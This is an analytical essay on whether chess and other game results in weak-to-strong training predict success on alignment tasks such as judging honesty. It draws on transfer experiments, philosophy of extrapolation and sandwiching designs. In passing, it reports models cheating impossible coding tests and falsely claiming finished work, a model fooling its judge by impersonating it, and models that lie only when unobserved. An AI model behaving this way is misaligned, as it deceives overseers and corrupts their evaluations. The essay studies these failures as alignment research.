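Rewarding correct answers can also leave a model's explanations unreliable. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) fine-tuned a model to predict the best chess move and then applied reinforcement learning. The model played well, but its written reasoning was inconsistent with the moves it chose. Training on longer sequences of moves avoided the problem at about the same playing strength. Such inconsistency matters more on uncheckable tasks, because an evaluator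 who cannot check the answer directly, as one can with a chess move, may have to rely mostly on the explanation.

### From checked answers to open-ended conversation

All the tests in the table have answer keys. A study that started from mathematics instead of games gives better evidence about tasks without them. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-4B on 5,000 prompts each, varying the prompts and the source of the reward. The reward came from either a verifier, which compared the final answer with a known one, or a reward model trained on human preferences. The table also includes General-Reasoner, an existing model of the same size trained on 230,000 questions with checked answers. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard test open-ended conversation by having another language model compare the replies with a reference model's.

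| Prompts and reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Many subjects, verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| General-Reasoner | 77.0 | 85.4 | 30.3 | 65.0 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
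| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics problems with checked answers improved conversation. The gain was 45% of that from chat training on AlpacaEval, and 71% on Arena-Hard. Some of it probably came from the model learning to answer questions at all, since it had only been pretrained. Checking answers in more subjects added little, and General-Reasoner did no better with 46 times as many prompts. Large further gains came only when the reward reflected human preferences and the prompts were open-ended.

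Training also transferred from chat to mathematics. The model trained on chat, which was never given a correct answer, did about as well on mathematics as the one trained on mathematics with checked answers. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may have learned something about correctness.

These models are small, and "many subjects" mostly meant science and engineering, so training on a much broader set of checkable tasks might work better. The conversation scores also measure what a judge model rates highly. Still, the finding fits with *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025), in which open models trained mainly on checked mathematics did worse than ordinary assistants on a benchmark of everyday requests. The training did not help with skills such as writing emails and drafting essay outlines.

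Some researchers try to make the open-ended task itself checkable. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) turned open-ended prompts into multiple-choice questions, so that a program could check which option the model picked. Across seven open-ended benchmarks, this beat training with a reward model by an average of 2.6 points for one model and 3.29 for another. Someone or something still has to decide which option is correct, and the new format doesn't improve that judgement.

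These experiments cover mathematics, science, code, logic and conversation, but none of the scores above measures whether a model reports what it believes or recognizes harm. There is reason to doubt that honesty improves along with reasoning. In tests by Ren and colleagues, models trained with more computation tended to be more accurate but less honest. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own evaluations on coding tasks that were impossible to complete, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These results show that a model can be good at coding without reporting honestly on its code, though they don't show that training on checkable code caused the behaviour.

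### The dispute over broader training

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects the gains to spread as training broadens. In a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he said that early language models, trained on a narrow range of text, generalized poorly to other kinds, and that generalization came when developers trained GPT-2 on text from across the internet. He thinks reinforcement learning is following the same path, from mathematics competitions to code and then to many other tasks. The aim is for the model to generalize, so developers don't have to teach it every skill.

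Patel objected that Amodei's emphasis on verification suggested he did not really believe the models generalize. Amodei replied, "We already see substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't." He still had a little doubt about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel. In his pessimistic case, models master every checkable task and many of those skills carry over to uncheckable tasks, but not to all of them.

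*On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview, mostly agrees with Amodei but notes that models often do worse outside their training distribution. It also points out that more tasks can be verified if their parts are checked separately. For instance, a program could check many of the calculations in a plan for a Mars mission, although those checks would not settle whether the mission is a good idea.

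Bowkis and colleagues reply that success on fuzzy tasks such as writing is poor evidence that skills spread from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones. Training with feedback on similar tasks explains the success without any transfer from mathematics or code. Such training would not work for fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, because human feedback on them is unreliable.

The experiment by Yin and colleagues supports this reply in part. Most of the improvement on AlpacaEval required feedback based on human preferences, although training on mathematics with checked answers alone also helped considerably. The same comparison is hard to run on the largest commercial models because their training mixes both kinds of reward. Amodei counts the subjective rewards of human feedback among the things that scale, so either kind of reward could have improved Anthropic's models on uncheckable tasks.

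Writing may be a weaker example than Bowkis and colleagues assume. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) notes that open-ended writing has no verifier and that models trained without one tend to produce "fluent but low-quality text". If raters reward fluency too readily, writing is partly hard to supervise too. That doesn't help Amodei's case, though, because these weaknesses in prose have persisted despite years of training on checkable tasks.

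The comparison with GPT-2 also has a gap. Researchers knew that GPT-2 generalized because they could measure how well it predicted kinds of text that earlier models had handled badly. Every transfer result from games to mathematics also depends on measured performance. No such measurement exists for judgements about whether a superhuman model is honest, so nobody could tell whether the generalization Amodei expects had happened.

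### Predicting the results of honesty evaluations

Developers can check some tasks that are much closer to alignment than chess is. Bowkis and colleagues describe a training proxy in which an agent meant to design honesty experiments trains by predicting the results of existing honesty evaluations. Those results are on record, so the agent's predictions are as easy to check as answers to a chess puzzle.

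There is good reason to hope this works. To predict how a model will answer under pressure to lie, an agent may have to learn what makes models lie, which would also help it design new experiments. But the agent learns only how models behave inside the evaluations.

Suppose that of 100 models, 60 are honest everywhere, 25 lie even during the evaluation, and 15 lie only when they think nobody will check. The evaluation fails the 25 and passes the other 75. An agent that predicts every result correctly scores 100% on the proxy, but developers who treated its predictions as judgments of honesty would wrongly accept 15 of those 75 models. A second agent that recognised the 15 as dishonest and predicted they would fail would score only 85%, so training would favour the first agent.

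An agent could also learn that the 15 models lie in private and still correctly predict that they will pass. It would score 100%, the same as an agent that had never suspected them of lying. Only the first agent could design an experiment to catch the 15, but developers could not tell from the proxy score which agent they had.

Bowkis and colleagues conclude that a training proxy is no better than the evaluations behind it. This holds for the failures that worry alignment researchers most, such as models that behave well only when tested. Failing to catch these models is a systematic mistake, which an agent can easily learn to reproduce. The conclusion is slightly too strong for random mistakes, because an agent trained on many results could average them out and judge honesty more accurately than any single evaluation, just as a strong student can outperform a noisy supervisor.

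A proxy can also stop being useful when developers use the agent on models unlike those it learned from. Bowkis and colleagues worry less about this because developers can keep training on data from real use. That works when the agent predicts evaluation results, since developers can score the predictions once the new evaluations finish, but they still couldn't score the experiments the agent designs.

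They see two ways to check whether a proxy works. Researchers could learn enough about generalization to predict when training on one task improves another, or they could get better at judging the true task, for instance with debate. For the first, they suggest training models on different proxies and testing them on research problems that scientists solved after the models' training cutoff. Older models would be useful because more research has finished since their cutoff. Such a test could compare chess, mathematics and predicted honesty evaluations as training for research judgement, using the same model and the same test problems for each.

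## What a success or a failure in a game allows one to conclude

A comparison like that would directly measure how much a game helps with research judgement. Without one, drawing a conclusion about alignment from a chess result requires an argument that connects the two. The over-optimistic, uninformative and lower-bound readings each have such an argument, and published experiments can test parts of all three.

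### The argument that games flatter the result

The case for calling game results over-optimistic goes like this:

1. A game removes difficulties that supervisors of real AI systems face, such as disputed answers, hidden evidence and prejudices that most supervisors share.
2. Removing a difficulty raises a method's score, or at least doesn't lower it.
3. So a method scores at least as well on a game as it would on the real task.

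Burns and colleagues come close to this view when they warn that their results may be too optimistic because today's students are poor at imitating their supervisors and pretraining text contains human-level answers. But neither reason is specific to games, and the second applies more to science questions than to chess puzzles.

A game removes difficulties, but this can be expected to raise scores only if everything else stays the same. Replacing a question about honesty with a chess puzzle also adds difficulties, because the student has to calculate several moves ahead, write out one of dozens of possible moves, and manage with less help from its pretraining text.

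The 2023 results show that the difficulties a game adds can matter more than the ones it lacks. With plain fine-tuning, students recovered less of the performance gap on chess than on the language tasks, even though chess has a clean answer key and complete information. As students grew larger, the share they recovered fell on chess and rose on the language tasks.

A defender of the argument could fairly reply that the language tasks are not the real target either, and that reward modelling, the setting closest to alignment, did worst. Except with the smallest supervisors, plain fine-tuning did work less well on preferences than the chess results suggested. But it worked better than they suggested on questions about science or sentiment, so somebody who had only the chess results could not have known whether to adjust them up or down.

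The premise can also fail because PGR depends on the ceiling model's score as well as the student's. Suppose a supervisor scores 50%, a student 60% and the ceiling model 90%, for a PGR of 0.25. The researchers then make the task more realistic by hiding some evidence. The supervisor never used that evidence and still scores 50%, but the student drops to 58% and the ceiling model to 70%. PGR rises to 8/20, or 0.4, even though the student is less accurate. To tell whether a difficulty hurts, researchers should therefore compare the students' accuracies as well as their PGRs.

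The argument is much stronger when it is limited to experiments that keep the task fixed and add one difficulty, because these show how much that difficulty lowers performance. The SciQ experiment did this with supervisors' mistakes. Students trained on random mistakes did far better than students trained on the same number of systematic ones. This supports a claim about systematic mistakes, which human supervisors probably make, but not a claim about games in general.

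### The extrapolator's circle

The argument that game results are uninformative is more radical:

1. A result on a game is evidence about honesty or harm only if the two tasks are alike in the ways that matter to the method.
2. The only way to find out whether they are alike is to measure the method on honesty or harm.
3. Somebody who can do that has no need of the game, and somebody who can't has no reason to trust it.
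4. So a game is either unnecessary or untrustworthy.

The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), a book about how biologists and social scientists apply findings from one population to another. For example, researchers give a suspected poison to rats because they can't give it to people, but to know that rats are a good substitute, they would seem to need to know already what the poison does to people. Some critics of animal experiments use the circle as an objection. Social scientists call the general problem external validity, as Russo points out in *Comparative process tracing* (2009).

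Bowkis and colleagues describe the same difficulty for training proxies, but they don't conclude that training on them is useless.

*Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, a 2025 forum post, is more sceptical of the whole research programme. It argues that the effect is unreliable because it varies by domain and works poorly for reward modelling. According to the post, a researcher behind the 2023 study said they had not been working on the idea because it sometimes doesn't work.

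One way to escape the circle is to assume that a finding carries over unless there is a specific reason to doubt it. Steel calls this simple induction and rejects it. *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott's review of Steel's book, explains that people have fewer reasons for doubt when they know less about the two populations, so the rule makes extrapolation look safest where they know least.

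Steel answers that people can often learn enough about the target without measuring the whole effect there. He recommends comparative process tracing, which means comparing how the process works in the two cases at the points where they are most likely to differ. *Models and mechanisms* also proposes this method to justify extrapolation when the animal and the human differ in important respects and researchers know little about the human case.

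Steel's main example concerns aflatoxins, poisons produced by mould. They cause cancer in rats, but experiments had not found this effect in mice, so it was unclear which animal was the better guide to people. Researchers compared how the three species break the poison down. The first phase was similar in all of them, but in the second, mice made the poison harmless very effectively, while rats and people did not. Researchers could therefore conclude, without giving anyone the poison, that the rat was the better model.

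Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, explains why a few comparisons can be enough. Some stages near the end of a process are bottlenecks that any effect must pass through to reach the outcome. If the poison's effect shows up at a bottleneck in people, any differences earlier in the process have not blocked it. Khosrowi notes, however, that not everyone accepts that the aflatoxin research escaped the circle.

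### Comparing a game with an alignment task

In weak-to-strong training, the supervisor looks at some evidence and writes labels, the student learns a rule that fits those labels, and the student then applies the rule to new questions. A game and an alignment task are most likely to differ in what the supervisor can see, how regular its mistakes are, and which rule is easiest for the student to learn. Researchers can study some of these differences without solving alignment, for example by checking whether people's mistakes follow a pattern.

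A student can beat its supervisor only by disagreeing with it. If the two give different answers to 4% of the questions, their accuracies can differ by at most 4 percentage points, because they are both right or both wrong on the rest. Researchers can measure disagreement without an answer key, so they can do it for judgements of honesty. If a method makes students disagree with their supervisors on 30% of chess puzzles but only 1% of honesty questions, those students can beat their supervisors by at most one percentage point on honesty.

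Measuring how often a student agrees with its supervisor can rule out a large gain, but it can't confirm one, because a student that disagrees on 30% of the questions may be better or worse than its supervisor. In the 2023 results, agreement fell in all three settings as students grew, but PGR rose on the language tasks and fell on chess. Measuring agreement alone would have missed this difference, which made bootstrapping (replacing one large jump between models with several small ones) useful on chess.

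Burns and colleagues suggest other properties that researchers may be able to measure without correct answers. Drawing out the right behaviour should not require changing the student much, and the student's answers should be consistent with one another and across different wordings of a question. These checks also catch failures more reliably than they confirm success, because a model that always says what its supervisor wants to hear can be consistent too. In an early experiment, the team rewarded students for giving the same answer to a question and its rephrased version, and found no improvement on the language datasets they tried.

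Khosrowi doubts that Steel's method works when what is being predicted has never happened. In the aflatoxin case, people had already eaten contaminated food and some had developed liver cancer. It was unclear whether aflatoxin had caused the cancer, because many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes the same cancer. Policymakers more often want to predict the effect of something new.

His example is a plan to hand out free bed nets against malaria. The nets work only if people hang them over their beds, and in some places people have used them for fishing instead. Data from a region that has never had free nets can't show whether its residents will hang them or fish with them.

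Any claim about how well people can supervise a superhuman model is a prediction of this kind, since nobody has done it yet. Khosrowi's suggestions for the bed nets carry over only in part. He proposes testing the insecticide on mosquitoes from the region, which checks one step without distributing any nets. The equivalent is to study how human raters make mistakes, which is possible now because the raters already exist. He also proposes asking residents what they would do with a net, though he warns that their answers may be unreliable. Researchers cannot question a model that does not exist yet. They could ask a current model how its successors would behave, but there is little reason to trust the answer.

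Adjusting a chess result for known differences is also risky. A researcher might measure how PGR changes with the size of the gap on chess, then use that trend to predict PGR on preferences at a wider gap. Khosrowi points out that this works only if the factor has the same effect in both places. In one of his examples, extra lessons help pupils at one school, but at another they lead classmates to look down on the pupils who need them, and test results fall. Student size also had opposite effects on chess and the language tasks, so an adjustment based on chess would have shifted the prediction in the wrong direction.

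A game result is informative unless a method is equally likely to succeed on the game whether or not it works on the real task. Suppose half of all candidate methods work on honesty, and 80% of those also work on chess, compared with 60% of the rest. A success on chess then raises the probability that a method works on honesty from 50% to 0.4/0.7, or 57%. A failure on chess lowers it to 0.1/0.3, or 33%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but even a moderate link between the tasks makes the game somewhat informative.

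Repeating the chess experiment ten times would add much less than ten times the evidence, because every repetition leaves out the same features of real supervision. The forum post proposes a similar limit for training, in which a student would treat the weak model's labels as soft evidence and their total influence would stay below a fixed amount, however many there were. Readers of a long series of chess papers could sensibly limit their confidence in the same way.

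### Three claims called a "lower bound"

People can mean three different things when they call a game result a lower bound:

- The difficulty claim is that the real task is at least as hard as the game.
- The score claim is that a method will score at least as well on the real task as it did on the game.
- The elimination claim is that a method that fails on the game will also fail on the real task.

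The difficulty claim and the score claim conflict. If honesty is harder to supervise than chess, a method should do worse on honesty, so its chess score is an upper bound, as in the over-optimistic reading. The score claim is that the game score is a minimum. This depends on the opposite premise, that the game is the harder task, and on the further premise that a method able to cope with the harder task can also cope with the easier one.

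Burns and colleagues come close to the elimination claim when they conclude that plain RLHF will "likely" scale poorly to superhuman models. They rely on poor results in reward modelling as well as chess, and they do not treat the failure as proof.

A simple model shows what would make the elimination claim a guarantee. Suppose tasks have several kinds of difficulty, and a method can cope with a certain amount of each. The method succeeds on a task only if it can cope with as much of every kind as the task requires. In an invented example, chess requires 3 units of calculation and no resistance to shared prejudice, while judging honesty requires 1 unit of calculation and 2 units of resistance.

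| | Calculation it can handle | Shared prejudice it can handle | Chess | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 3 | 0 | Succeeds | Fails |
| Method B | 1 | 2 | Fails | Succeeds |

A team that used chess to choose between these methods would keep method A and discard method B, which is the one it needs.

If honesty were at least as hard as chess in every respect, any method good enough for honesty would also be good enough for chess, so a failure on chess would rule the method out for honesty. This inference no longer holds if chess is harder in even one respect. For example, if chess requires more calculation than honesty does, a method could calculate too poorly for chess but well enough for honesty.

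The difficulty claim has the same requirement. Honesty is harder than chess for method A, but chess is harder for method B, so which task is harder depends on the method. The ranking holds for every possible method only if one task is at least as hard as the other in every respect. The score claim requires the game to be the harder task in every respect. Chess and honesty probably meet neither condition, because chess needs more calculation and a supervisor of honesty has less of the evidence.

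### Testing the claims on real methods

Bootstrapping improved results on chess but not on reward modelling. If reward modelling stands in for the real task, this is a direct counterexample to the claim that success on a game guarantees success on that task.

The confidence loss, which pulls a student towards its own answer, weakens the claim that failure in a game rules a method out for alignment. It produced the largest gain of any method on the language tasks. But it needs answers that can be rounded to yes or no, so it doesn't fit chess, where a position can have dozens of possible moves, and it was not tried there. A team that developed methods only on chess would have had no reason to keep it. So a method can be unsuitable for a game because of the form of the answers, which has little to do with how difficult alignment is. Many questions about harm can be put as yes-or-no questions,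 so they suit the confidence loss better than chess does.

The same method, the confidence loss, is also an exception to the simple model, which assumes that a method that works on a large difficulty will work on a smaller one. On the language tasks, it helped greatly when the gap between supervisor and student was wide but did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning when the student was smaller, even though a narrow gap would seem easier to bridge. Researchers who tried it first on a narrow gap, thinking this was the easy case, might have given up on it.

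The conclusion about RLHF is better supported, because reward modelling and the real task both concern people's preferences. Burns and colleagues also have reasons to expect the superhuman case to be harder, though a smaller gap between supervisor and student could make it easier. Their plan for alignment assumes a gap of at most about four orders of magnitude of effective computation, and their experiments covered up to seven. But PGR in reward modelling stayed low even over small gaps, so a smaller gap alone would probably not make plain RLHF work well.

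A result in one case can be a legitimate lower bound for another if someone has compared the two at an intermediate stage. Aflatoxin damages DNA by attaching to it, and researchers found substantially less attached aflatoxin in live rats than in human cells in a dish. Trott infers that the effect in rats could be a lower bound for the effect in people, but he adds that a sceptic would also want to see rat cells tested in a dish.

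To treat a chess score as a minimum for how well a weak-to-strong method will work on honesty, researchers would need evidence that honesty is easier to draw out of the student model than good chess moves are. The evidence so far is mixed. Large language models do seem to represent whether a statement is true, but narrow truth probes did little better than guessing when the model was going along with a user's mistake. Until researchers can compare the two tasks, they have no good reason to assume that a method will do at least as well on honesty as on chess.

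### What a game can show by itself

Some conclusions from chess hold whether or not chess resembles alignment tasks such as honesty. One is that weak-to-strong generalization is possible. A single chess student that solves more puzzles than the supervisor whose labels it trained on refutes the claim that a student can never do better than its supervisor.

A success in a game shows only that weak-to-strong generalization can occur under the conditions tested. The forum post argues that if the gap between student and supervisor keeps widening and the student has enough labels, the student must eventually learn to mimic its supervisor. It also suggests that students may improve by falling back on the closest thing they saw in pretraining, which in many domains would limit them to the best human performance. A chess student that outperforms a small model is consistent with both claims, so its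 success can't settle whether people could supervise a model that is better than the best people.

Games also make it easier to find out why a method fails, because researchers can rule out causes that they couldn't rule out elsewhere. For example, when training on easy chess puzzles brought no improvement on the hardest ones, Burns and colleagues knew that bad labels were not the cause. Had this happened with judgements of harm, researchers would have had good reason to blame the labels and might have spent months collecting better ones.

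Once researchers know what caused a failure in a game, they can look for the same cause in the real task. Kenton and colleagues had the correct answers, so they could tell that their model was fooling its judge. It did this by writing comments that impersonated the judge. Developers do not need an answer key to find such comments, so they can search for them in conversations about medicine or honesty. They would probably miss tricks that this model did not discover.

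Games also let researchers add one feature of real supervision at a time. To imitate hidden evidence, they could show a chess supervisor only half of the board while the student sees all of it. To imitate a shared bias, they could have every supervisor recommend a capture whenever one is possible. They would then train a second student on equally accurate labels with random errors. An engine can grade both students' moves, and because everything else is the same, any difference must come from the pattern of mistakes.

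Suppose the student with the prejudiced supervisors solved 45% of the puzzles and the other student solved 60%. This would be good evidence that a shared prejudice can seriously harm a student's performance even when the student has all the information it needs. It would not show that a prejudice lowers accuracy by 15 points in judgements of honesty. Khosrowi describes Steel's method similarly, as a way to carry over the claim that one thing affects another, but not the exact size of the effect. Even the direction of an effect can change between tasks, as it did with student size, so researchers should repeat the experiment on a few very different games before they rely on the result.

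Burns and colleagues recommend this kind of variation for studying superhuman models before they exist. They advise researchers to list the assumptions behind a result, change them one at a time, and trust the result more if it holds. Some assumptions cannot be tested in a game. For example, their own plan assumes that pretrained models will not be deceiving their developers from the start, and a student model's strength at chess is almost no evidence of whether that is true.

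### Tests between games and the real target

A better way to reduce this circularity is to use tasks that are closer to alignment but still have answers. In one such design, called sandwiching, the model knows more about a subject than the people who supervise it but less than the experts who check the result. Burns and colleagues say their own setup resembles sandwiching, but with weak and strong models in place of weak and strong humans.

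In a sandwiching experiment on medical advice, people without medical training would judge a model's replies, perhaps with help from another AI system. Researchers would train the model on those judgements, and doctors would mark its later replies. A second copy of the model, trained on the doctors' judgements, would provide the ceiling. The researchers could then calculate PGR as usual, but the weak labels would contain real human mistakes.

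Carro and colleagues tested part of this with debates, which helped people correct false beliefs but did not consistently help model judges. However, the study measured the judges' verdicts, not what a student model would learn from them.

Existing data would allow a fuller test at little cost. In the MultiPref dataset, crowd workers and experts judged the same AI replies, so the crowd could serve as the weak supervisor and the experts' judgements as the answer key. The crowd's accuracy is about 76% on pairs where the two crowd workers agreed with each other and the two experts did too. Researchers could train one student on the crowd's labels and another on the experts', then test both on pairs that neither had seen. The open models that Jha tested already leaned towards the crowd's judgements, so a student might copy the crowd's mistakes instead of correcting them.

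Bowkis and colleagues recommend tasks that specialists find easy to judge and laypeople find hard. If laypeople make only random mistakes on such a task, the experiment is too easy. The most useful tasks are ones where specialists agree and most laypeople make the same mistake. Researchers can check both conditions before they train anything.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving an AI agent the notes, code and meeting records from a project completed after the agent's training data ends, then comparing how well it continues the work with how well people did. They also suggest having non-experts solve completed research problems with help from agents, using different ways of dividing and reviewing the work. In a related exercise, one team would tell an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team would try to find them with an agent's help.

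These are proposals rather than results, and they have practical problems. Less research has been finished since a newer model was trained, so there are fewer problems to test it on. Results may also circulate in talks or drafts before publication, and a model trained on them would look like a better judge than it is.

| Test | Who supervises | Where the answers come from | What the test still leaves out |
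|---|---|---|---|
| Chess puzzles | A small model | An engine or a list of solutions | Human mistakes, hidden evidence and disputes |
| Sandwiching | People without expertise | Experts | Mistakes that the experts share |
| Finished research | People or models that don't know the outcome | Later findings | Questions that nobody has settled |

To find out how well game results predict results on alignment tasks, researchers could rank several weak-to-strong methods by their results on chess, rank the same methods in a sandwiching experiment, and compare the two orders. Three methods would be too few, because the orders would match by chance one time in six. With five methods, the probability of a chance match is one in 120.

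Burns and colleagues built a small record of how well results carried over from a substitute other than games. They often trained linear probes instead of whole models, because probes are much quicker to train and showed similar trends. Bootstrapping and the confidence loss both looked promising with probes before they worked with full fine-tuning. Two simpler confidence losses also helped with probes but generally did less well than the main one with full fine-tuning, so probes were a useful but imperfect substitute. The team could learn this only because it had correct answers against which to check both the probes and the fully fine-tuned models.

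If chess predicted the results of sandwiching experiments well, researchers would be justified in using it to choose methods for tasks that experts can check. That record would be weaker evidence about tasks beyond the experts' ability. Bowkis and colleagues point out that researchers can currently test alignment methods reliably only on models that are weaker than people. Repeating the comparison with each new generation of models would provide a partial check. If chess became a worse guide to the sandwiching results as the models approached the experts' level, researchers would have a strong reason not to rely on it beyond that level.
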